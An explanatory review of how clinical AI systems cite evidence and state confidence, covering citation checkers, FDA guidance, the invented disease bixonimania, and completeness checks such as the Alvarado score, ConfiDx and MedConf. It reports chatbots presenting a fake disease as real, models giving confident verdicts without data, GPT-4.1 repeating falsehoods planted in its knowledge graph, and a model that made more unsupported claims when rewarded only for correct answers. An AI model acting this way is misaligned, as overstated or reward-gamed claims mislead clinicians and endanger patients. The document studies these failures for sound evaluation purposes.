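A quotation can be word for word correct and still be the wrong evidence. For example, "rectal bleeding" can be quoted exactly from a note that says "denies rectal bleeding". A note about colon cancer may refer to the patient's father, and a symptom on an old problem list may have gone away years ago.

In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) built a check for such mistakes. Their system reads clinical notes from a public health system in Dallas and decides whether each note documents any of six possible warning signs of colorectal cancer, or a family history of the disease. When it answers yes, it must quote the note.

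VERGE tests each quotation in two stages. It first checks whether the quotation appears in the note, using exact matching and several measures of similarity. A language model then reads the whole note and judges whether the quotation affirms the finding, refers to the patient at the right time and supports the finding directly. If a claim fails either stage, another step proposes a correction and VERGE checks the claim again. After five unsuccessful rounds, the claim goes to a person.

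In one case, the system answered that a patient had abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation was genuine, so it would pass the first stage, but it described rectal bleeding. The second stage caught the mismatch, and VERGE changed the answer to no, which matched the clinician's label.

VERGE flagged 367 of 4,033 claims. Of these, 222 failed the test of clinical meaning, 46 had only a weak match in the note, 13 had no usable quotation and 8 quoted text that was not in the note. A claim could fail in more than one way. Hooman and colleagues conclude that the main error was real text applied to the wrong finding. Their figures support a slightly broader conclusion, because the 222 failures also include problems such as negation, timing and the wrong person, which the paper does not count separately. Not every flagged claim was wrong,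 and VERGE kept its original answer for 226 of them.

The checks improved the results overall. Of the answers that changed, 98 became correct and 35 became wrong. The share of "yes" answers that were correct rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, while the share of true cases the system found barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.2%. These results come from one health system, one clinician's labels and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the mix of errors may differ in newer systems.

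### Was the relevant evidence retrieved at all?

An AI system can cite well and still leave out most of the important evidence. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 AI systems to write reference entries on 50 kinds of tumour and compared the entries with the World Health Organization's classification of tumours. The task is closer to writing a textbook than to diagnosing a patient, but it allows a direct comparison between citation quality and evidence coverage.

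| System | Citation consistency | Share of reference claims covered |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3-Plus | 97.1% | 28.3% |
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro | 96.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.8% | 34.2% |

Baichuan-M3-Plus had the best citation consistency of all 17 systems but covered less than a third of the claims in the reference text. Coverage was especially low for claims about differential diagnosis, where doctors have to tell similar diseases apart. On average, the systems reproduced only 22.2% of these claims.

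A claim passes the citation consistency check if a cited page opens and concerns the same or a closely related topic. A claim that a mutation shortens survival would therefore pass even if the cited study found that it lengthens survival. In the score for finding sources, 40% depends on how many references a system cites compared with the original, so a system that cited enough irrelevant papers would score 0.40. The best system scored 0.496. Low coverage doesn't prove that an entry is wrong, because the entry may contain correct facts that the reference text omits.

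CliniCARE-Bench shows a milder version of the same problem in patient records. Gemini 3.1 Pro supported 90% of its claims but addressed only 60% of the required findings. The systems also missed relevant guidelines. Between 76% and 90% of the documents they cited applied to the case, but they cited only 41% to 70% of the applicable documents.

Claims of absence are particularly hard to check because there is nothing to cite. CliniCARE-Bench gives an agent credit for a correct search that returns no results, since an empty result can show that nobody did a test. VERGE searches the whole note again whenever the system answers that a symptom is absent. Just over half of its flags, 189 of 367, came from text that appeared to affirm a symptom the system had missed.

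In one CliniCARE-Bench case, a patient with cirrhosis came into hospital with fluid in the abdomen and a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. An infection of the fluid could have triggered the disturbance, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems instead gave a definite yes or no, with 78% to 100% confidence, and seven of them treated the infection as ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to get credit for mentioning the missing test, but it answered no with 88% confidence.

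### Reviewable sources in official guidance

Citations can save a clinician time. In the kidney example, she could open two laboratory entries and confirm the rise in creatinine without searching the whole chart. She would also see that the evidence for the contrast dye was only an order. Duke's Scout tool cites the record for each claim, so its users can check claims this way. The benefit depends on people checking the citations, and Agnoli and colleagues note that people who see an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources.

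US regulation gives this kind of review a formal role. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the waveform of a heart tracing. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

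Image classifiers remain medical devices even if they explain their answers well, because they fail the criterion on images. The requirement that the basis for an answer be reviewable matters more for software that works from text, such as a language model that reads notes. The guidance is not binding, and none of the four criteria sets a standard for calibration.

A reviewer needs more than a list of sources. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent. A doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to open the sources.

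Another law firm, Katten, adds that the software should present relevant information about the patient together with other knowns and unknowns. For the patient with the CT scan, the unknowns would include whether she is on dialysis. Her doctor could not learn this by checking the five claims in the agent's report.

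## Why a fully sourced diagnosis can still be overconfident

Suppose an AI system reads the record of a patient with chest pain and reports a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with 90% confidence. It cites a note that her left leg is swollen and a guideline that links leg swelling to clots. Her doctor opens both sources and finds that they say what the system claims. She might then reason as follows:

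1. Every cited source exists.
2. Each source supports the claim attached to it.
3. The claims support the diagnosis.
4. So the evidence justifies the stated confidence.

A provenance check tests the first premise, and a source-grounding check tests the second. The third premise is also true here. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because evidence can support a diagnosis strongly or weakly. Suppose that 10% of such patients have a clot and that leg swelling has a likelihood ratio of 3. (All the numbers for this patient are invented.) The swelling raises her probability from 10% to 25%. A scan result with a likelihood ratio of 100 would instead raise it from 10% to 92%. Both findings support the diagnosis, but only the scan could justify 90% confidence.

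A defender of the argument could read the third premise more strictly, so that it means the claims make the diagnosis as probable as the system says. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already contains it, and neither check tests that stricter premise. Getting from the sources to the confidence takes four further premises:

- No decisive finding is missing.
- The sources are reliable.
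- The sources are independent of one another.
- The conclusion is no stronger than the sources allow.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for breaking arguments into parts helps show where these premises fit. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built software that uses this scheme, described in *GroundWork*. In the patient's case, the swollen leg is the grounds for the diagnosis. The warrant is the rule that leg swelling makes a clot more likely, and the backing is the research behind that rule. The 90% is a qualifier, which states how strongly the conclusion holds. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the conclusion would fail, such as a recent injury that explains the swelling. Source checks cover the grounds and sometimes the backing, but overconfidence is a fault in the qualifier. Four professionals who tried the software also distinguished the role evidence plays in an argument from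 its standing, which depended on factors such as its credibility and recency.

### Missing findings

A system can leave out evidence that is in the record. Suppose the patient also had a negative blood test for clotting, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers her probability of having the disease from 25% to 3%. A report that omits this test can still pass a check of all its citations.

Citing only the results that support a diagnosis can produce very high confidence in it, even if every citation is accurate. The earlier patient whose six test results cancelled out had a 50% probability of disease. A report that cited only the three results favouring disease would give a probability of 98%.

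The decisive finding may also not exist yet. If nobody has done the blood test or a scan, 25% is still the right probability for the patient with the swollen leg, and a system has no basis for raising it to 90% without a test result that supports the increase. The baby with Hirschsprung disease was in this position before his biopsy, when the model was already highly confident but wrong more often than right. The model could have cited an accurate source for his vomiting, his swollen abdomen and the obstruction, and still been badly overconfident.

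### False statements in a traceable evidence base

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a system's evidence is wrong. The paper's system, HEG-TKG, uses a database of linked facts (a knowledge graph) about six rare nerve and muscle diseases, grouped into three pairs that doctors easily confuse. The facts carry identifiers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each case, the system retrieves the relevant facts, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write a report with citations.

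The researchers inserted 15 false statements, five for each pair of diseases. Some swapped the antibodies that mark two similar diseases. Others swapped the ages at which boys with two forms of muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk, or named the wrong first treatment. GPT-4.1 gave the correct information anyway for 12 of the 15 statements, mixed false and correct information for one, and repeated the falsehood for two.

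Both of those failures concerned treatment. One report warned against corticosteroids in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard care. The other recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and called immunoglobulin ineffective, which is the opposite of what the evidence shows. With only 15 tests, the rate at which the system follows such errors could plausibly be from 4% to 38%.

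Ahmed and colleagues report that the citation trail made all 15 errors detectable, meaning that a reader could trace each statement to its listed source. This doesn't show that a busy doctor would do so, or would recognize the error after reading the source. Tracing a statement also helps only if the source doesn't support it. A doctor who looked up a genuine paper cited for the claim about corticosteroids would presumably find that the paper didn't support it. If the paper had made the same false claim, she would have found the claim confirmed.

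The 12 correct answers came from what GPT-4.1 had learned in training, which overrode the evidence it was given. Ahmed and colleagues write that language models without the graph lack this resistance to false evidence, but that is doubtful, since the same model would have the same training without the graph. A source-grounding check that compares a report only with the supplied evidence would pass the two reports that repeated the falsehoods and could fail a report that corrected them.

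### The disease that did not exist

A false claim can also begin in the literature. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

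In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania, a condition that never existed, as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. One AI tool reported that it affected one in 90,000 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. A diagnostic system that used this figure as its pre-test probability would start from a prevalence that wasn't based on any patients.

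The chatbots suggested bixonimania less readily when given only symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that they first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The news reports quote individual replies, so they show that chatbots accepted the disease but not how often or how confidently.

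It is also unclear how much the planted papers contributed. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from the web gets into training data. But the first preprint came out on 26 April 2024, so any chatbot that described the disease that month must have drawn on either a preprint that was only days old or the blog posts. Live web search seems a more likely route than training, which takes much longer.

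Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then cited the fictitious disease in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a peer-reviewed study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article 16 months later. In its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal gave the reason as three irrelevant references, including the one to the invented disease, and noted that the authors disagreed with the decision. During those 16 months, a system could have cited a real, peer-reviewed article that named bixonimania as a condition, and the citation would have passed both kinds of check. By spring 2026, some chatbots expressed more doubt. ChatGPT said the disease was probably made up or fringe, though Perplexity still described it as emerging.

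Most bad research contains no deliberate clues that it is unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues cite an analysis by Gibson and colleagues of 124 peer-reviewed studies that built clinical prediction models from public datasets of unverified origin. Statistical anomalies suggested that some of the data was fabricated. Three of the models have entered clinical practice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

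The blog posts, preprints and journal article look like five sources for bixonimania, but they all go back to one team. Patient records can create the same illusion when staff copy text from one note to the next. Suppose an emergency doctor records the swollen leg and the admitting doctor pastes the sentence into her own note. The system cites both notes and treats them as two findings:

counted once: 0.111 × 3 = 0.333, a probability of 25%

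counted twice: 0.111 × 3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%

Both notes exist, both mention the swollen leg, and both concern the right patient, so every citation passes. But copying a sentence doesn't make anyone more likely to have a clot. One in four patients with a swollen leg has one, however many notes mention the swelling. More copies make the error worse:

| Notes that mention the swelling | Confidence if each counts as new evidence | Patients who have a clot |
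|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |

Four copies of one weak finding are therefore enough to produce the 90% in the system's report. Language models don't usually multiply likelihood ratios explicitly, so the table shows how large the error could become, not how often real systems make it.

If the second note had instead reported a different finding with a ratio of 3, independent of the first, 50% would have been correct. Many pairs of findings are only partly independent. Leg pain, for example, tends to accompany leg swelling whether or not there is a clot. Suppose pain alone also has a ratio of 3. Of 240 patients with swelling, 60 have a clot. If 48 of those 60 also have pain, as do 90 of the 180 without a clot, then pain has a ratio of only 1.6 among patients with swelling. Of the 138 patients with both signs, 48 have a clot, or 35%.

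HEG-TKG's confidence ratings can count the same evidence twice. The system gives a fact a confidence of 0.70 if one language model extracted it from one article, and 0.85 if two models extracted it or two articles support it. Two models can raise a fact's rating by reading the same abstract. Their agreement is good evidence that they read the abstract correctly, but not further evidence that the abstract is true. Two separate articles may also share a dataset, as some of those in the analysis by Gibson and colleagues might.

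### Conclusions stronger than the research

GRADE, a standard system for rating the strength of a body of medical evidence, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low (Guyatt et al., *BMJ*, 2008). For questions about treatment, randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, conflicting or imprecise results, or different patients or outcomes from those in question, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Studies of a diagnostic test's accuracy can start at high without being randomized.

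A GRADE rating describes certainty in the evidence, not the probability that a patient has a disease. If a patient's initial probability is 10%, leg swelling with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it to only 25%, even when the certainty in that ratio is high. If a few small studies give another finding a ratio of 20, with low certainty, the true ratio might be as low as 5. From the same 10%, a ratio of 20 gives a probability of 69%, and a ratio of 5 gives 36%. A report that cited the studies accurately but gave only the 69% would omit most of the uncertainty.

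Ahmed and colleagues map their ratings to GRADE certainty levels. Gold facts, which come from curated references, count as high certainty, silver facts (0.85) as moderate, and bronze facts (0.70) as low. But these ratings mostly reflect where a fact came from and how many articles or models support it, while GRADE rates the quality of the studies. A claim made by two small, flawed studies would count as moderate. A result from a large, careful trial would count as low if only one model had extracted it and no other article reported it.

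Claims that cite higher-quality sources can even be less well supported. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1, which had also written the reports, compare 200 claims with the abstracts they cited. It judged that 53% of the claims followed from the abstract, 46% neither followed from it nor conflicted with it, and 1% contradicted it. The paper's summary combines the first two groups as "99% claim-support agreement", which makes the result sound much better than it is. None of the seven gold claims followed from their abstracts, while 78 of the 116 bronze claims did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the abstracts of guidelines and reviews, which describe what the paper covers and leave the clinical details to the full text.

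A language model can also overstate a good study by leaving out its limitations. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. All ten are more than a year old, and the study tested summaries of research rather than diagnoses.

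The celiac test from earlier shows how such a summary could distort a diagnosis. At 95% specificity, a positive result raises the probability of celiac disease from 10% to 67%. But if the 95% comes from a study of patients at specialist clinics, and specificity in general practice is only 85%, then for a general-practice patient the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 6 and the probability from 67% to 40%. A summary that gives the specificity as 95% repeats the study's figure correctly but omits the group it applies to, and a checker that looks only for the figure would accept it.

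### How far better checks could go

Besides checking that each source exists and supports its claim, a program could search the record for findings that contradict the diagnosis, look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, detect copied sentences, and compare the strength of each claim with its source.

Some evidence suggests that stricter checks during training can reduce unsupported claims. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small model to search medical sources and answer exam questions. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim followed from its own citation, the unsupported share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%.

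Chen and colleagues also score overclaiming separately from factual support. Their example is a system that recommends the right drug but reports a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events when the reduction in the trial was 14%. Another language model scored how well systems avoided overclaiming, from 0 to 5, with higher scores being better. Chen and colleagues' model scored 4.40 and GPT-4o scored 4.15. The training would not have protected their model from bixonimania, however, because a claim that followed exactly from the fake preprint would have earned full credit.

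Checking the quality of sources also takes information from outside the report. Ahmed and colleagues had three language models judge how verifiable reports were, on a scale from 1 to 5. HEG-TKG's reports scored 4.59. Reports that GPT-4.1 wrote without an evidence base scored 4.34, although they contained almost no citations that a reader could look up. These scores reflected how well referenced the reports looked. After the judges received the results of a PubMed search for every citation, the score for GPT-4.1's reports fell to 1.38, while the score for HEG-TKG's rose slightly to 4.65.

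Even with outside information, each extended check would leave something untested:

| Premise | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No decisive finding is missing | Search for contrary evidence and compare the record with a list of required findings | A finding that nobody recorded or put on the list |
| The sources are reliable | Look up retractions and rate the quality of studies | A swapped blood sample, or a false paper that nobody has exposed |
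| The sources are independent | Detect copied text and shared datasets | Findings with a common cause, or papers that repeat the same hidden error |
| The conclusion is no stronger than the sources allow | Compare the wording and numbers of each claim with its source | A final probability that is too high |

How much these gaps matter depends on the case. A program that read the bixonimania papers in full could have rejected them immediately, because their text revealed the hoax. A forger intent on deception would leave out such clues. A list of required findings could reveal that a scan is missing, but only for diseases with written requirements.

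The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix by checking more sources. The guideline supports the modest claim that "leg swelling makes a clot somewhat more likely." But no note or guideline states this patient's probability of having a clot, so the 90% at the top of the report can't be checked against a source. It can only be tested by checking the system's calibration against patients' outcomes.

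## Measuring weakness against clinical rules and diagnostic criteria

Medical guidelines often list the findings a doctor needs before making a diagnosis, although they don't give an individual patient's probability of disease. A program can compare such a list with the patient's record and identify what is missing. This measures the weakness of the evidence without relying on the system's own confidence. The simplest lists to use are the point scores that doctors already apply by hand.

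### A score with the blood tests missing

The Alvarado score adds up points for eight findings in a patient who may have appendicitis. The table applies the weights given in *Comparison of Alvarado score, appendicitis inflammatory response score (AIR)* to a hypothetical patient who has not had a blood test.

| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pain that has moved to the lower right abdomen | 1 | 0 |
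| Loss of appetite | 1 | 0 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 1 | 1 |
| Tenderness in the lower right abdomen | 2 | 2 |
| Rebound pain (pain when the doctor releases pressure) | 1 | 0 |
| Raised temperature | 1 | 1 |
| High white blood cell count | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| High share of neutrophils, a type of white cell | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 to 7 |

Alvarado, who devised the score in 1986, explains in *How to improve the clinical diagnosis of acute appendicitis* that both blood findings come from the same blood count. One missing test therefore leaves 3 points unknown. The possible range is easy to calculate:

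lowest score = points for findings known to be present

highest score = lowest score + points for findings that are unknown

*The Alvarado score for predicting acute appendicitis* (Ohle, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2011) treats 1 to 4 points as low risk, 5 or 6 as intermediate and 7 to 10 as high. This patient's range of 4 to 7 spans all three bands. She reaches 7 only if both blood findings are abnormal, so her record is not enough to tell whether she is at high risk.

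The same missing test can be harmless in another patient. Someone with all six of the other findings already has 7 points, and no blood result can take the score below the cut-off. Someone with 3 points can reach 6 at most, which is still below the cut-off. Whether the missing findings could change the conclusion is therefore a better measure of weakness than how many are missing.

Even a complete score may not support a confident diagnosis. In the review by Ohle and colleagues, 82% of patients with appendicitis scored 7 or more, and 81% of those without it scored less. A score of 7 or more therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 ÷ 0.19, or 4.3, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 81%. Reaching 90% would require a starting probability of about 68%. Ohle and colleagues conclude that such a score is not specific enough to send a patient straight to surgery, and *Machine-learning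 based prediction of appendicitis for patients presenting with acute abdominal pain* treats such a score as a reason to consult a specialist or order a scan.

### A small test of a completeness rule

Yin tried a rule of this kind on a DeepSeek language model's diagnoses in *Grading the Graders*, a preprint from August 2026. The model got all 10 textbook cases right and gave acceptable answers to 8 of 10 harder ones. In the two failures, it reached a confident conclusion from too little evidence. For example, it gave a diagnosis with 70% confidence when the case had no laboratory results.

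Yin then wrote a rule that checks whether a case contains the laboratory information a diagnosis needs. The rule flagged all three overconfident answers and raised no false alarms. But the cases were fictional and very few, and Yin had tuned the rule on them. Even without that tuning, catching three out of three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

One of the three failures the rule flagged is also questionable. A human reviewer had marked that answer correct, and Yin judged it a failure after the rule flagged it. By the reviewer's original label, the rule caught two failures and raised one false alarm. The test also did not compare confidence with accuracy over many cases, so it doesn't show whether 70% was too high.

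Yin next replaced the handwritten rule with the Alvarado score and had a program search the case text for the score's eight findings. When some were missing, the program calculated the range of possible scores. One of the overconfident answers concerned a patient whose score could be from 3 to 8, so the program flagged it. It did not flag the case of another patient, whose range was 7 to 9 because the neutrophil count was missing, since even the lowest possible score reached the cut-off. The program flagged the same three answers as the handwritten rule had, so the change made the rule easier to justify but did not improve its results.

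### Diagnostic criteria as training labels

Most diagnoses don't have a point score, but professional associations publish criteria for many of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, used such criteria to teach models to recognize when evidence is incomplete. They collected the criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system and applied them to hospital notes with the diagnosis removed.

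Language-model agents marked the statements in each note that met a criterion. Zhou and colleagues left all of this evidence in half of the notes and labelled them complete. They masked some of it in the other half and labelled those uncertain. Medical experts checked that the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 of these notes, and called the resulting models ConfiDx. The models learned to name the disease, list the findings that support it, decide whether the evidence is complete and explain which criterion is unmet. In one case, ConfiDx diagnosed acute liver failure but flagged that the criteria require ruling out earlier cirrhosis, which the record had not done. The patient might instead have had long-standing cirrhosis that had suddenly got worse.

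Before training, the best of the four models recognized only 5.7% of the incomplete notes. After training, the models recognized 59% to 66%. The share averaged 47% for six diseases that were not in the training data and 50% for notes from a different hospital system.

The best version's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.709. Because half the notes were incomplete, this implies that the model wrongly flagged about 20% of the complete ones. False alarms would be a bigger problem if incomplete records were rarer. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of US primary care in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information. If ConfiDx performed equally well there, it would flag about 90 of the 136 incomplete records in every 1,000, along with 173 complete ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right.

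ConfiDx was much worse at explaining the uncertainty than at detecting it. On the main test, its explanations of what was missing were right only 21% to 25% of the time. On the six unfamiliar diseases, it also named the correct disease in only 26% to 29% of notes, and a model that picks the wrong disease will check the record against the wrong criteria.

Zhou and colleagues also tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports, giving them the correct diagnosis and its criteria. In 52% of cases on average, these models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient, compared with 80% to 90% for the versions of ConfiDx. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced all five.

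Masked notes are an imperfect substitute for notes with real gaps. When a doctor has not ordered a test, the rest of the note usually reflects that decision, whereas a masked note may still discuss the removed result. The labels also have only two values, so a note that lacks one minor criterion counts as uncertain, just like a note that lacks four important ones. Neither label gives the probability that the diagnosis is right.

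In a further experiment, clinicians diagnosed 200 of the notes about unfamiliar diseases. ConfiDx received their diagnoses and produced its own assessment, which the clinicians could use to revise their answers. On their own, the clinicians did better than ConfiDx at all four tasks. With its help, one group improved by 10.7% at recognizing uncertainty and by 26.3% at explaining it. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Some of the improvement may have come from the clinicians looking at each case a second time.

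The clinicians' diagnoses became hardly any more accurate, although a different diagnosis from ConfiDx was a useful warning that theirs might be wrong. ConfiDx's diagnosis matched the group's first diagnosis in 158 cases, and the clinicians were wrong in 10 of these (6%). It differed in 42 cases, and they were wrong in 28 (67%).

### Supporting, missing and contradictory findings

ConfiDx depends on criteria that people have collected in advance. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents MedConf, which instead assembles a list of expected symptoms for whatever diagnosis a model proposes.

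In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. MedConf searches medical texts for the disease and retrieves the 15 most relevant passages. The model turns these into a list of symptoms and rates the importance of each. It then compares the list with what the patient has said and sorts the symptoms into three groups:

- **Supporting:** the patient has the symptom, such as the fever.
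- **Missing:** the patient's information doesn't mention it.
- **Contradictory:** the patient's information conflicts with it.

Finally, the model gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Its instructions are to give more weight to important symptoms and to lower the confidence when symptoms are missing or contradictory. Here several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is 30. There is no fixed formula, so a doctor can inspect the list but can't recalculate the 30 as she could an Alvarado score.

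Ren and colleagues compared MedConf with 27 existing ways of measuring confidence, including stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They used 583 cases from three collections and gave the models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of the information in each case. They tested all 27 methods on the open model Llama-3.1 but only 11 on GPT-4.1, because the others need access to a model's internals.

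The table shows how well each method ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones (AUROC) and how closely average confidence followed accuracy across the six levels of information (correlation, where 1 is perfect). The rival AUROC is the highest among the leading methods Ren and colleagues chose for comparison.

| Model and cases | AUROC, MedConf | AUROC, best rival | Correlation, MedConf | Correlation, best rival |
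|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, synthetic patients | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Llama-3.1, exam cases | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic patients | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4.1, exam cases | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

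MedConf ranked answers better in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.11, but it did not consistently track accuracy better as information accumulated. With GPT-4.1, simply asking the model for its confidence tracked accuracy at least as well as MedConf on all three collections.

Confidence can correlate strongly with accuracy and still be too high or too low. Suppose that as a model receives more information, its accuracy rises from 10% to 60% and its confidence rises from 90% to 95%, both in equal steps. The correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 80 percentage points at the start and 35 at the end. Ren and colleagues do not report calibration error, so their results don't show whether a MedConf score of 30 means a 30% chance of being right.

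Other tests suggest that checking findings one by one does help. When the researchers repeated part of a conversation in different words, which adds no new evidence, MedConf's scores for the same patient varied by 12% on average, compared with 48% for stated confidence. Removing the importance ratings lowered its AUROC on the synthetic patients from 0.772 to 0.639. (The paper's main comparison gives the starting figure as 0.722, so the true drop may be smaller.)

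In simulated consultations, an agent asked questions until its confidence passed a threshold. It made the right diagnosis 36% of the time whether it used MedConf or stated confidence, but the conversations averaged 18 utterances with MedConf and 25 with stated confidence.

MedConf compares the patient with the proposed disease but not with the alternatives, a weakness that these tests don't isolate. Suppose each of five symptoms occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 85% of patients with another. A patient with all five matches the list for the first disease perfectly, but each symptom has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or 1.06. If the symptoms are independent and the two diseases were equally likely to begin with, all five together raise the probability of the first disease from 50% to 57%.

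### Rating whether a text is sufficient

A system that answers from retrieved documents needs a more general test, because its questions may not match any list of criteria. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite, plausible answer to the question. An incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

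A language model doesn't need the right answer to rate whether a text contains enough information to answer a question, so a system could use the rating while it is working. Joren and colleagues tested this on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled. Given instructions and one example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The questions were about general knowledge rather than medicine, and the models date from 2024.

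When the text was insufficient, the leading models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, but they were also right 35% to 62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the model could answer without the text, or the text supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. Sometimes the rating was wrong.

An insufficient text therefore doesn't justify a confidence of zero. Unlike a rating of the text alone, Li and colleagues' definition accounts for this because it is based on how often a particular model succeeds. Joren and colleagues addressed the problem by combining the rating with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, but the rating brought no improvement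 for one combination of model and dataset.

A text can also be sufficient even if it is false. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this because a system can't check the text against an answer it doesn't have. The invented papers on bixonimania would count as sufficient for a question about what causes the disease.

### When the standard is absent, misread or misleading

ConfiDx covers only 18 diseases partly because Zhou and colleagues left out those without clear diagnostic criteria. For the excluded diseases, a completeness check has no criteria to compare the record with. MedConf can still assemble a list from medical texts, but if experts disagree about what the diagnosis requires, the list will depend on which passages the search finds.

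Appendicitis, by contrast, has several scores to choose from. *Diagnosis of Uncomplicated and Complicated Appendicitis in Adults* notes that international guidelines from 2020 recommend two newer ones, the Appendicitis Inflammatory Response (AIR) score and the Adult Appendicitis Score. Both use C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that the Alvarado score doesn't include. A record without this test can be complete for the Alvarado score but leave up to 2 points of the AIR score unknown. The Alvarado bands also vary between sources. The article that supplied the weights above calls appendicitis "most likely" only above 7 points, so the patient with a range of 4 to 7 can't reach that band whatever her blood test shows.

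The score also depends on extracting the findings from the notes correctly. A program that overlooks the "no" in "no loss of appetite" would move a patient with a score of 6 into the high-risk band. Yin's program used keyword searches of this general kind, and the paper gives no error rate for them.

Sometimes the record lacks the detail a clinical score needs. Celik, Pehlivan and colleagues (2026) calculated Alvarado scores from emergency department records in Istanbul for *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis*. The data combined tenderness, rebound pain and guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) into a single yes-or-no finding. A "yes" could mean tenderness alone, worth 2 points, or tenderness with rebound pain, worth 3. Celik and colleagues gave every "yes" the full 3 points. A program that did the same would report an exact score where the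 record supports only a range.

A complete and correctly extracted score can still mean different things in different patients. Ohle and colleagues compared the number of appendicitis cases the score predicted with the number that occurred. The two agreed well in men. In women, the score predicted 1.8 times as many cases as occurred in the intermediate band and more than five times as many in the low band. A system that used the same probabilities for everyone would be overconfident about appendicitis in women, even with every finding recorded.

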